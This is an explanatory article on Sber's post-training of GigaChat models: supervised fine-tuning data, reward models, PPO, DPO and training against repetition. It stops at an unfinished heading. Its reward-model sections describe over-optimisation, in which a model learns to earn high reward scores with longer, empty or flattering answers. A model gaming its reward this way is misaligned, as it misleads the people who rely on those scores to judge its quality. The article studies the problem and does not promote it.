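# How Sber aligns GigaChat: instruction tuning, preference optimization, reinforcement learning and refusals

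## GigaChat's training stages and its supervised fine-tuning

GigaChat is the name of both a family of Russian-language AI models made by Sber, Russia's largest bank, and the chat assistant that runs on them. Sber launched the assistant in April 2023. The models are large language models, programs that have learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. To turn them into an assistant, Sber trains them further to answer requests, call outside tools when needed and refuse some requests. This further training is called post-training.

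### The models

Most of what Sber has published about the early part of post-training concerns a fairly small model, GigaChat-20B-A3B. *GigaChat Family* (Mamedov, Kosarev and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a Mixture-of-Experts model with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), of which it uses only about 3.3 billion on any one token (a word or piece of a word). Sber released three versions for anyone to download: the base model, an "instruct" version that can hold a conversation, and instruct 1.5, which adds training on preferences. The paper also reports test results for GigaChat 2, Sber's proprietary line, as it stood in March 2025.

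In November 2025 Sber released the weights of the far larger GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, which has 702 billion parameters, before it had finished training (Hipolito, 2025, *Sber unveils open-source AI suite for Russian language & media*). GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, the same size, reached the public leaderboard of MERA, a Russian-language benchmark suite, on 26 March 2026. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra came out in July 2026 with 432 billion parameters. On 10 September Sber announced GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning, which works through a problem before it answers. Vedomosti's *«Сбер» выпустил первую в России открытую модель ИИ с режимом рассуждений* (2026) described it as the first open Russian model of that kind.

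GigaChat 4 followed on 26 November 2026, at Sber's AI Journey conference. It has 708 billion parameters, according to Antipov's *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (2026). It combines instant answers and reasoning in one model, according to ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026).

### From predicting text to answering requests

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Sber trained the 20B-A3B base model this way on about 9.5 trillion tokens before extending it to longer documents. The resulting model is good at continuing a document and not much else, which makes it awkward to use. To get a proof of the fixed-point theorem from a base model, *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, the readme on Sber's salute-developers GitHub account, uses the Russian prompt "Below I wrote a detailed proof of the fixed-point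 theorem:" and lets the model continue. For the finished assistant, the example in *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, Sber's model card for that release, simply asks for a proof of the theorem.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gets a model from the one behaviour to the other. Developers collect requests, pair each with a good answer, and adjust the model so that the good answer becomes more probable. For a request x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the usual form of SFT minimises

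L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

with the sum running over the tokens of the answer. This is the same prediction task as in pre-training, done on different text. The limitation is that the model only ever sees answers to imitate. Nothing in the formula tells it that one decent answer is better than another, or that a particular mistake is a bad one.

Preference pairs supply that information. Each pair consists of one request and two answers, one of them marked as better. Developers can use the pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that learns to give the better answer a higher score. In reinforcement learning, the assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is called online reinforcement learning, or online RL, when the assistant keeps writing new answers during training. Alternatively, developers can use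 Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the pairs without a reward model.

Sber relies heavily on arena scores to measure the result. A judge, usually another AI model, compares two answers to the same request, one from the model being tested and one from a fixed opponent. The score reflects how often the judge prefers the tested model's answer, and it means little without the opponent's name. Sber's card for *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* lists a score of 82.1 on a test called Arena Hard RU but doesn't name the opponent. The later card for 3.5 Ultra lists the same 3.1 model at 38.3 on Arena Hard Ru, against OpenAI's GPT-5. The test may have changed a little between the two cards, but most of the drop is presumably due to the tougher opponent.

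### Which model went through which stages

Sber's pipeline has grown longer over time. In the table, "not mentioned" means the stage does not appear in Sber's paper, readme or card for that model.

| Model | Stage 1.5 | SFT | DPO | Online RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20B-A3B instruct | not mentioned | yes | no | not mentioned |
| 20B-A3B instruct 1.5 | not mentioned | yes | yes | not mentioned |
| GigaChat 2 | not mentioned | yes | yes | not mentioned |
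| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | not mentioned | implied | no full stage | not mentioned |
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | yes | yes | yes | not mentioned |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| GigaChat 4 | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |

Some of these cells are based on little evidence. The GigaChat 2 row relies on one sentence, in which Mamedov and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot reproduce the proprietary models because Sber keeps their fine-tuning and DPO datasets closed. The 3 Ultra Preview readme does not list the post-training stages. Sber calls the model an instruct model, which implies SFT, and mentions only on the 3.1 card that the preview lacked a full DPO stage. The evidence for 3.1 is much stronger, because the GigaChat team gave the same sequence of pre-training, Stage 1.5, SFT and DPO in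 its leaderboard entry, MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026). "Unclear" in the last two rows does not imply that Sber has withheld the stages.

Stage 1.5 is Sber's own term for a stage between pre-training and SFT. For GigaChat 3.1, Sber used it to add harder material in mathematics, finance, physics, engineering, biology, chemistry and medicine. The stage seems close to what other developers call mid-training.

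Post-training takes little energy compared with pretraining. Mamedov and colleagues estimate carbon emissions of 251 tonnes for training the 20B-A3B base model, 253 tonnes for the instruct version and 255 tonnes for instruct 1.5. These figures appear to be cumulative, in which case each round of post-training added less than 1% to the total.

### How Sber built the fine-tuning data

Sber relied on what the paper calls professional AI trainers for its SFT data. They worked on Tagme, Sber's crowdsourcing platform, where a project called Dialog Creation produced conversations on many subjects. The trainers annotated every SFT dialogue and judged responses on criteria such as whether they followed instructions, took account of the context, and were factually accurate and safe.

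For a given conversation, several variants of the model each produced a response, and the trainers picked the best. Sber also used metadata on the dialogues to balance the dataset and analyse errors. Human preference therefore already decided which answers the model imitated during SFT, although preferences usually come in at a later stage. Unless trainers rewrote the answers they chose, which Mamedov and colleagues don't specify, the examples could be no better than the best response the variants produced. The paper has no figures on how many trainers took part or how often they agreed, and it doesn't reproduce their guidelines, so it is hard to tell what "safety" meant to a trainer choosing between two answers.

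The second source of data was Sber's pre-training corpus, from which it generated new, domain-specific training examples without trainers writing dialogues. This was meant to counter language models' tendency to forget facts that appear in only a few of their training documents. Sber used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model receives a relevant document along with the question, and credits the approach to the report on Meta's Llama 3 models. Sber's description is only a couple of sentences long, but the general idea is that a model with the document can write a reliable answer, which is then used to train a model that will have to answer without it.

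The finished dataset for the 20B-A3B instruct model held about 250,000 items. Mamedov and colleagues give the shares; the counts below follow from them.

| Domain | Share | Approximate items |
|---|---|---|
| General world knowledge (web) | 34% | 85,000 |
| Science | 16% | 40,000 |
| Functions and API | 16% | 40,000 |
| Text editing | 12% | 30,000 |
| Chats | 10% | 25,000 |
| Long context (books) | 4% | 10,000 |
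| Code | 4% | 10,000 |
| Business specifics | 3% | 7,500 |
| Translations | 1% | 2,500 |

Half of the items teach the model to answer questions of fact or science. Function items, which cover cases where the model should call an external program such as a weather service, outnumber ordinary chats. Their share is striking for such a small model, but it fits a company that sells other businesses access to its models.

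Sber reports no separate category of dangerous requests paired with example refusals, although trainers considered safety when they chose between answers. Such examples may be among the chats or spread through the whole dataset, but nobody outside Sber can tell how many refusals the model saw in training. The safety criterion only affects the choice between answers when a request raises a safety question, so its effect depends on how many of the dialogues raised one.

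### What fine-tuning changed

Sber tested the base model and the instruct version on the same benchmark, MERA, so comparing their scores shows the effect of SFT fairly directly. Mamedov and colleagues report a total of 0.422 for the base model and 0.512 for the instruct version. The gains were uneven across tests. Scores rose from 0.127 to 0.325 on questions from Russia's school-leaving exam and from 0.608 to 0.853 on arithmetic with altered rules, but only from 0.675 to 0.728 on MaMuRAMu, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. This is roughly what one would expect if SFT mostly teaches a model to use what it already knows and to answer in the required form.

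The instruct model is poor at following instructions, which is odd because the paper lists this first among its criteria for trainers. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format, it scores 0.411, against 0.812 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.819 for a Qwen 2.5 model of similar size. On the coding test HumanEval, it scores 0.329, against 0.854 for the Qwen model. Mamedov and colleagues attribute the gaps in mathematics and programming to the model's small number of active parameters. That is surely part of the reason, but the small amount of code in the training data, 10,000 items, could also contribute, and they report no experiment that would separate the two explanations.

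### Choosing a checkpoint

Sber did several training runs with different settings and saved two checkpoints per epoch. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, and an epoch is one full pass through the data. Four three-epoch runs, for example, would produce 24 candidate models.

Mamedov and colleagues warn against choosing the last checkpoint of the longest run. With some versions of the dataset the best model appeared in the middle of training, and with others closer to the end. They don't explain why. The usual explanation is overfitting, in which a model makes so many passes over a small dataset that it starts to memorise the particular answers and gets worse at requests it hasn't seen. Different skills can also peak at different times, in which case the best checkpoint depends on the purpose.

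Sber's team compared checkpoints from all the runs using what the paper calls "a variety of heuristics based on specific needs", which drew on the same benchmarks that appear in the paper's results. These cover mathematics, code, general knowledge, cybersecurity knowledge and instruction following, along with MERA. The only test close to a safety test is ruHHH, a part of MERA in which the model picks the more honest, helpful or harmless of two answers. The paper does not report how much weight, if any, ruHHH carried in the choice. Choosing a checkpoint on the same benchmarks that are then reported also inflates the reported scores, because a checkpoint that scored well by chance is more likely to be chosen, though the effect is probably small with a few dozen candidates.

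### The data checks of GigaChat 3.1

There is no equivalent of the table of 250,000 items for the 2026 models. The GigaChat 3.1 card mainly describes how Sber filters data. It also links to a longer post on Habr, a Russian technology site, so Sber may have published details that the card omits.

Sber runs its training data through an internal pipeline called Revisor. For GigaChat 3.1, it added stricter checks on Markdown (the markup for headings, lists and bold text), LaTeX (the notation for formulas) and answer format. Formatting errors matter because the model learns to reproduce them, for example when a training answer contains a broken formula. However, an answer can pass these checks and still be wrong or harmful.

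Sber checked content separately, using AI judges to validate both the SFT data and the preference pairs for DPO. It matched the judge to the type of task and the structure of the response, which seems sensible because a proof and a friendly letter fail in different ways. Sber doesn't name the judges or say what share of examples they rejected, and the card has no list of criteria to compare with the four from 2025. It is also unclear whether human trainers still chose the answers, with the judges as a second filter, or whether the judges had taken over part of their work. This matters because a blind spot in a judge that filters training data ends up in the model, and the arena scores might not reveal it, since they usually come from AI judges too.

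Sber shifted the data towards what the product does, adding examples of searching the web and citing sources, running code on a user's files, personalisation, and multi-step work in which the model calls tools. The tool calls in these dialogues are executable, so a program can check whether they work without human review. Sber also revised its guidelines on writing and formatting to make answers more readable.

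Another change was aimed mainly at the cost of SFT. Graphics processors work most efficiently on rows of equal length, but dialogues vary widely in length. If a 500-token dialogue sits alone in an 8,000-token row, the hardware also has to process 7,500 tokens of filler. Sequence packing replaces the filler with other dialogues, so the same row can hold sixteen dialogues of that size. Sber combined packing with dynamic sequence parallelism, which spreads long sequences over several processors. It reports that the two methods, with some further optimisations, cut the cost of training significantly, especially on long documents, though the card gives no figure for the saving.

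## Reward models and reinforcement learning

*Investigating on RLHF methodology* (Kutalev and Markoff, 2024) is the most detailed public account of reinforcement learning around GigaChat. It describes building a reward model and using it to train a chat model, and reports both successes and failures. Kutalev and Markoff worked at SaluteDevices, a Sber group company in Moscow. The paper never mentions GigaChat and identifies two in-house models only by size, 7b and 29b (7 and 29 billion parameters). These were very probably versions of GigaChat, but outsiders can't match the results to any model that the public used.

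### A model that scores answers

Kutalev and Markoff built their reward model from their SFT model by replacing the last layer, which outputs a probability for every possible next token, with one that outputs a single number. The reward model takes a request and an answer as input, and its output at the final token is the answer's score.

For a request x with a better answer y_b and a worse answer y_w, training adjusts the scores r to minimise

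loss = −log σ(r(x, y_b) − r(x, y_w))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives the better answer 2.0 and the worse one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. With the two scores the other way round the loss would be 1.70, and training would push them hard in the right direction.

Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give a loss of 0.20, since the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. So training doesn't stop the model from scoring every answer to one request around 1 and every answer to another around 100. Kutalev and Markoff warn that a mediocre answer to the second request can easily outscore an excellent answer to the first.

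They likewise object to using the size of the gap between two answers' scores as a measure of how much better one answer is. This seems right, because the gap measures how predictable people's choice is. In a well-calibrated model, a gap of 1.5 corresponds to about an 82% chance that people would choose the higher-scoring answer. An answer that is only slightly better can therefore have a huge gap if everyone prefers it.

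To save memory, Kutalev and Markoff trained the reward model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices alongside each large one. They chose rank 128, at which the pair for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about a sixteenth as many numbers as the matrix itself. They also tried training the whole model and found no significant difference in quality. They argue that a reward model should, if anything, be larger than the model whose answers it judges, but theirs started from their own SFT model, so it was apparently no larger.

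### Unfamiliar answers and long answers

The first reward model was trained on answers from ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 and various versions of Llama and Mistral. Kutalev and Markoff then tested it on pairs of answers from their own model, which they wanted to improve. Its choices matched those of human assessors 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

RLHF researchers had already warned of this. A reward model is reliable only on the kind of answers it was trained on, and other companies' models write differently. The usual remedy is to keep collecting preference pairs from the latest version of the model, which means paying people to label each new batch.

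Kutalev and Markoff also found that training on one general set of preferences made the model better at some kinds of task and worse at others. They therefore split their data into ten task types and gave assessors separate criteria for each. Assessors judged answers to open questions first on truthfulness, then on completeness, clarity and conciseness. They judged chat answers on empathy, interest and style, and the criteria explicitly allowed the better answer to be less truthful. For every task type, they also judged whether answers were harmless and followed instructions accurately.

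Length was a bigger problem, because assessors preferred the longer answer in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the task. They weren't necessarily wrong, since complete answers are often longer. But a reward model could agree with them most of the time just by favoring the longer answer, without learning anything about quality.

To test whether a reward model would judge answers by length, Kutalev and Markoff trained one on a dataset where the better answer was longer as often as it was shorter. They then measured its accuracy separately on the two kinds of pairs. The results were encouraging on test pairs from the same dataset. For summarization, for example, accuracy was 0.781 when the longer answer was better and 0.594 when the shorter one was. The results were much worse on the target model's own answers, shown in the last two columns of the table below. The first column of figures describes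 the original preference dataset.

| Task type | Pairs where the better answer is longer | Accuracy when longer is better | Accuracy when shorter is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 74% | 0.588 | 0.452 |
| Chat | 77% | 0.649 | 0.444 |
| Closed questions | 68% | 0.613 | 0.567 |
| Text generation | 65% | 0.653 | 0.618 |
| Open questions | 73% | 0.538 | 0.500 |
| Summarization | 78% | 0.717 | 0.337 |
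| Rewriting | 72% | 0.714 | 0.455 |
| Translation | 70% | 0.722 | 0.365 |
| Classification | 66% | 0.678 | 0.456 |
| Extraction | 56% | 0.746 | 0.364 |

In eight of the ten task types, the reward model's accuracy was at or below chance when the shorter answer was better. When assessors preferred the shorter of two summaries, the model picked the longer one about two-thirds of the time, even though conciseness was one of the criteria for summaries. Kutalev and Markoff conclude that the model learned little besides length from their training. They cite *A Long Way to Go* (2023), in which Prasann Singhal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about reward models trained on public preference data.

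The conclusion may be a bit too harsh for text generation and closed questions, where the model beat chance in both columns. But the accuracy figures average 0.56, the same as in the first attempt. If these figures come from the length-balanced model, as the order of the paper suggests, balancing did little to improve accuracy on the answers that mattered.

Some of the disagreement came from assessors' mistakes. Kutalev and Markoff examined pairs where the reward model contradicted the human label and found that many of the labels were wrong. But random mistakes would only pull accuracy towards 0.5, so they can't explain an accuracy of 0.337.

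### Training with PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm in these experiments, processes requests in batches. The reward model scores the finished answers, and another model, the critic, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the answer's reward minus the critic's prediction. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, and PPO limits how much the probabilities can change in one step.

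The score alone would be a dangerous target, because the model could drift into odd text that the reward model happens to rate highly. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. In its usual form, the reward for an answer y to a request x is

R = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))

where π is the probability of the answer under the model in training, π_SFT is its probability under the original, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer 20 times as probable as it used to be, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points.

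This set-up needs four models at once: the one in training, the original SFT model, the reward model and the critic. At two bytes per parameter, four copies of a 29b model take up 232 gigabytes before training starts. An Nvidia A100, the type of processor Kutalev and Markoff used, has at most 80 gigabytes of memory. Two common complaints about PPO are the computing resources its critic needs and its sensitivity to settings. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) repeats both in arguing for simpler methods.

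LoRA solved most of the memory problem. Kutalev and Markoff loaded the SFT model once and represented the other three models as sets of adapters on top of it, with extra output layers where needed, so switching between models only requires changing adapters. They still needed a cluster, and for the 29b models they split the work across processors more aggressively.

Keeping training stable was harder. The reward model's scores vary widely in level and range, as might be expected when nothing fixes their scale from one request to the next. Kutalev and Markoff first tried a published remedy that rescales each score by a moving average and standard deviation, but training still often collapsed without warning.

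They got much better results by normalising the advantages within each batch. This is usually done by subtracting the batch's average from each advantage and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. Advantages of 1, 2 and 3 then become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and so do advantages of 100, 200 and 300. This keeps the updates about the same size throughout training, which makes it possible to find settings that work for a long run.

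The drawback of normalisation appears late in training, when scores have stopped rising and the remaining differences between answers are mostly noise. Normalisation still scales these differences up to the usual size, turning advantages of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 into −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The model therefore keeps taking full-sized steps in more or less random directions and gradually gets worse.

Someone therefore has to stop the run in time or lower the learning rate. Kutalev and Markoff tracked general benchmarks during training, including HumanEval, the mathematics test GSM8K and the knowledge test MMLU, and stopped when the score on one began to fall. As a result, the final model lost little or nothing on them. These benchmarks are a reasonable way to detect a broad loss of ability, but they wouldn't show that the model's answers were becoming padded or evasive.

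### Higher scores, mixed answers

The average reward score, which PPO optimizes, rose steadily during training and ended well above the SFT model's score on the same requests. At first the answers also grew longer as their scores rose. Later the scores kept rising for other reasons, so the model had learned more than to write longer answers.

People were less impressed, and in side-by-side comparisons of the 7b model before and after PPO, they rated the trained version better on some types of task and worse on others. Kutalev and Markoff suggest that the reward model was less accurate on the tasks where the model got worse. The table above makes this plausible, but they don't test it, for instance by checking whether the tasks with the lowest accuracy in the table were also the ones where the model declined most.

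This problem is called over-optimisation. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a course text, describes it as a model learning to get high scores from the reward model with answers that are formally correct but empty or flattering. The penalty for drift slows this down by keeping the trained model closer to where it started, but it can't fix a reward model that gives the wrong answers higher scores.

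A reward model trained on fresh pairs from the 7b model itself might have done better. Kutalev and Markoff considered it too expensive to build a large dataset of such pairs and constantly update it as new SFT versions appeared. The rest of their paper covers DPO and a cheaper way to find preference pairs that resemble the model's own answers.

### Online RL in GigaChat 3.5 Ultra

Sber brought reinforcement learning back in July 2026 with GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, which went through online RL after DPO. The model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, calls online RL the "headline addition" of the release and credits it with the gains in instruction following and arena scores. The table gives most of the card's scores for the finished assistants.

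| Test | What it measures | 3.1 Ultra | 3.5 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | precise instructions | 31 | 43.66 |
| Arena Hard Ru | judged preference against GPT-5 | 38.3 | 69.5 |
| Ru LLM Arena | judged preference against GPT-5 | 38.2 | 62.9 |
| Arena Hard Logs | judged preference against GPT-5 | 55.5 | 71.4 |
| TAU2-bench | using tools in service dialogues | 41.87 | 68.71 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software bugs | 8.6 | 42.6 |
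| Live Code Bench v6 | programming problems | 49.29 | 56.2 |
| MATH 500 | mathematics | 83 | 86 |
| MMLU-Pro | multiple-choice knowledge | 73.61 | 75.68 |
| RubQ_Ru | factual questions in Russian | 76.11 | 81.01 |
| Natural Plan | planning trips and meetings | 31.6 | 27.14 |
| MERA Text | broad Russian-language suite | 71.2 | 67.3 |

The large arena gains put GigaChat 3.5 level with the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3.2, which scores 69.3 on Arena Hard Ru. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from online RL, because Sber also changed the model's architecture. GigaChat 3.5 has a new mixture of attention layers, a new method of normalising signals inside the network, and 28 billion active parameters, compared with 36 billion in *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*. Sber had to train a new base model for it, probably on updated data.

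Before any post-training, the 3.5 base model beat its predecessor by 2.7 points on the card's average of general tests, by 1.4 in mathematics and by 5.2 in code. Those gains alone don't easily explain jumps of 16 to 31 points on arenas, so something in post-training probably mattered a great deal.

Online RL may not explain the arena scores, though. SWE-bench Verified rose by 34 points and TAU2-bench by 27, and Sber does not credit either gain to online RL. If other changes in the same release could produce gains that large, they could also have contributed to the arena scores. Comparing the model just before and just after online RL would settle the matter, but the card doesn't include that comparison. Sber has released a set of training checkpoints for 3.5, and if they include the model after DPO, outsiders could run the comparison themselves.

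The model card doesn't explain the fall on MERA Text. The earlier figure matches the 0.712 in MERA's public entry for *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, so the drop isn't due to an inflated starting point. A general loss of knowledge seems unlikely, because scores on MMLU-Pro and the Russian factual questions both rose. Training for answers that judges like may have made the model worse at the short, strictly formatted answers that many MERA tasks require. The new architecture could also be responsible.

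The card does not name the algorithm or the source of the reward, and refers readers to a Habr article for details. The reward could come from a learned reward model, as in 2024, from an AI judge, or from programs that check whether an answer follows an instruction. Program checks would fit the improvement on IFBench, and a reward model or AI judge would fit the arena gains, so Sber may well have used a mixture.

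A reward from an AI judge would have the same weakness as the AI judges that filtered the data for 3.1, and the arena scores could rise even if users didn't like the answers any better. In the 2024 experiments, a score rose while human opinion stayed divided. The 3.5 card has no human comparisons by task type. It also has no figures on answer length, which would be the first thing to check.

### Automatic checks in GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning

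In September, Sber disclosed more about GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning, at least about the reward. Its press release, which a Nizhny Novgorod news site ran as a labelled advertisement (В городе N's *Сбер разработал новую reasoning-нейросеть, которая уже доступна пользователям и разработчикам*, 2026), says the model solved mathematical and coding problems step by step in several different ways. An automatic check identified the attempts that reached the right answer, and training reinforced those.

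This kind of check avoids the worst problem of 2024. A wrong answer to an equation stays wrong however long it is, and the check works equally well on any model's answers. But it only covers tasks with a definite right answer, which leaves out most of what people want from a chat assistant, including tact and sensible refusals. It can also reward bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck, unless something also checks the steps.

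Even here the algorithm is unclear. Dexter (2026), in *Российский ответ на DeepSeek R1 и OpenAI o4-mini*, reports that the check selected successful attempts for use in further training. That description fits both online reinforcement learning and a simpler method in which developers collect correct solutions and fine-tune the model on them. If the model got two of eight attempts at a problem right, fine-tuning would train it only on those two, while reinforcement learning would usually also make the six failures less likely.

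The press release is also ambiguous about whether the reasoning model started from the raw base version of 3.5 Ultra or from the finished assistant, so it is hard to tell whether the reasoning model inherited the earlier DPO and online RL.

Sber reports that scores rise with reasoning from 44 to 77 on IFBench and from 56 to 85 on Live Code Bench v6. Both starting figures agree with the 3.5 Ultra card. Sber also reports a rise from 64 to 80 on Natural Plan, but the card lists 3.5 Ultra at 27.14 there. Sber may have used a different version of the test or scored it differently, but for now that gain is best ignored.

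The IFBench result is the most interesting of the three. The score rose by 33 points, compared with fewer than 13 between 3.1 and 3.5 Ultra, even though the press release mentions only mathematics and code as training tasks. Perhaps the model misses fewer requirements because it can reread them before answering. Sber may also have trained it on instruction-following tasks and not mentioned them.

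### GigaChat 4

For GigaChat 4, released in November, even the source of the reward is unclear. According to CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026), the model can make a plan, carry it out, check the result and correct its own mistakes, and can work in the background for several hours. It does this in a software environment with access to code, files, search, outside services and other models. Sber also released a smaller version, GigaChat 4 37B, for running agents on limited hardware (Сергеева, *Сбер представил флагманскую модель GigaChat 4*, 2026).

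Developers often train such abilities with reinforcement learning on whole tasks, where the reward depends on the final outcome. Automatic checks would suit programming tasks, where tests can check the code. They would be much less useful for long research tasks or reports, where a person or another model has to judge the quality of the result. It is unclear which of these methods Sber used for GigaChat 4, or whether it used online RL at all.

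## Direct preference optimization in GigaChat

DPO doesn't need the reward model or the critic that PPO uses, and the assistant doesn't write any answers during training. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method in May 2023. According to *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course on RLHF, most open chat models had stopped at SFT at that point, and developers took until about autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work.

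### The standard loss

DPO starts from the same preference pairs as a reward model and uses nearly the same formula. The difference is where the scores come from. An answer's score is now β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since SFT. For a request x with a better answer y_b and a worse answer y_w, training minimises

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_b|x) / π_SFT(y_b|x)) − β log(π(y_w|x) / π_SFT(y_w|x)))

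where π and π_SFT are, as before, the probabilities under the model in training and the frozen SFT model. Each logarithm is a log-ratio. It is 0 if the answer is as probable as before, positive if it has become more probable and negative if it has become less so. At the start both log-ratios are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two log-ratios.

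This choice of score comes from the mathematics of RLHF. With a reward r and a penalty of strength β for drifting from the SFT model, the best possible model gives each answer the probability

π(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last part depends only on the request, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, and the DPO loss remains. In theory, then, DPO aims at the model that RLHF would reach with a reward model fitted to the same pairs.

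The constant β controls how far the model moves from the SFT version, and a larger β keeps it closer. If the gap between the log-ratios is 8, a β of 0.1 gives a score difference of 0.8, and training continues to widen the gap. With a β of 0.5, the difference is already 4, and training barely widens the gap further.

DPO's inventors recommend training on pairs of answers generated by the model being trained, known as on-policy data. The loss directly adjusts only the probabilities of the two answers in each pair. If the model would never have written either one, adjusting them may do little for the answers it does write.

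### Three trials on the 7b model

Kutalev and Markoff tested how much this matters by training their 7b model on three sets of pairs. The last two columns compare each resulting model side by side with the SFT model across the ten task types.

| Preference pairs | Epochs | Learning rate | DPO wins to SFT wins | Task types that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 200,000, answers from other models | 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 57 to 43 | some, clearly |
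| about 380,000, filtered by perplexity | 2 | 10⁻⁸ | 64 to 36 | two, slightly |
| about 11,000, the model's own answers | 6 | 10⁻⁷ | 64 to 36 | none |

Kutalev and Markoff first ran DPO on preference data they had already collected. The model improved on average but got worse on particular tasks, and they considered this trade-off unacceptable.

For the smallest set, the 7b model wrote several answers to each request, and the researchers picked the two that differed most. Three assessors labelled each pair. Kutalev and Markoff kept a pair only if the assessors agreed, so the 11,000 pairs required 33,000 judgements, plus those for the pairs they discarded.

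The second set was an attempt to get the same benefit without new labels. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For an answer of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If it gives every token a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity, since it tends to choose tokens that it considers probable. The filter has four steps:

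1. The 7b SFT model answers a set of requests for each task type. The researchers calculate the perplexity of every answer and find the 95th percentile for each type, the value that 95% of the answers stay below. They don't use the maximum because a few freak answers would set it far too high.
2. They merge their own preference pairs with Nectar, a very large public dataset, and calculate the perplexity of both answers in every pair, again with the 7b SFT model.
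3. They keep a pair only if both answers fall below the cutoff for its task type.
4. They balance the result so that no task type has more than twice as many pairs as another.

If the cutoff for summaries were 6, the developers would keep a pair with perplexities of 3 and 5 and discard a pair with 3 and 9, even if the answer with perplexity 9 was excellent. For a new SFT version, they only need to rerun the steps, which takes computing time but no human labour.

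The filter selects only roughly for what the paper calls "on-distribution" answers. Perplexity is an average, so an otherwise ordinary answer with one very surprising claim can pass. The filter also has no lower limit, so bland text that is more predictable than anything the model would normally write passes too. Still, the filtered pairs matched the score of the on-policy ones, at least on the overall average.

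It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the filter, because the second trial also added Nectar, and Kutalev and Markoff didn't train on the merged data without filtering. The third trial used on-policy answers, but it also had cleaner labels than the others because of the three assessors.

The trials also differed in how much training they involved. With a batch size of 256 in all three, the first took about 780 steps, the second about 2,970 and the third about 260. Multiplying steps by learning rate roughly indicates how much training could change the model. By that measure, the first trial could change it about 2.6 times as much as the second and three times as much as the third, so some of the damage in the first trial may be due to heavier training. Kutalev and Markoff partly guarded against this by choosing settings for each trial separately and considering only models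 whose benchmark scores hadn't fallen.

The paper also doesn't give the number of comparisons. A 57 to 43 split could be due to chance if there were only 100, but that would be very unlikely with 1,000. The two slight declines in the second trial each rest on even fewer comparisons, so they might be noise.

Kutalev and Markoff tried two other ways to save on labelling, and neither worked. They used GPT-4 and their own 29b model to choose the better answer, but the choices matched those of human assessors only about half the time, the rate expected by chance. They also had the model improve its own answers, but assessors thought only about half of the new versions were better. The first result is relevant to GigaChat 3.1 because AI judges validated its preference data. Such judges have improved a lot since 2024, but Sber hasn't published how often the newer ones agree with human assessors.

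### Training against repetition

Language models sometimes write the same passage again and again. Kutalev and Markoff used DPO on this problem too, following a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A program can detect repetition, so these preference pairs need no human judgement.

They counted an answer as repetitive if a string of more than 20 characters occurred at least seven times, or if one of more than 100 characters occurred at least twice in a row. They treated endless loops, in which the model repeats itself until it runs out of context, as a separate category. They took requests from their archive that had led to such answers, generated clean answers to the same requests and marked these as better. This gave about 40,000 pairs, of which the perplexity filter left about 7,000 for the 7b model and 6,000 for the 29b model.

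| Model | Endless loops | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| 7b after SFT | 2.19% | 11.7% |
| 7b after DPO | 0.42% | 3.55% |
| 29b after SFT | 9.41% | 20.43% |
| 29b after DPO | 2.42% | 8.71% |

These rates come from requests that Kutalev and Markoff chose because they tend to cause loops, so ordinary users would have seen far less repetition. The larger model looped more, which is a little surprising. The reductions are large in both models and seem more trustworthy than the preference results because nobody had to judge quality. The paper doesn't report whether this round of DPO changed the answers in other ways.

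The repetition problem persisted. On Hugging Face, where Sber publishes its models, a user complained that the 20B-A3B instruct model starts repeating itself almost immediately. One complaint is weak evidence, but that model had not been trained with DPO, and Sber was still working on repetition loops in 2026.

### The modified loss of instruct 1.5

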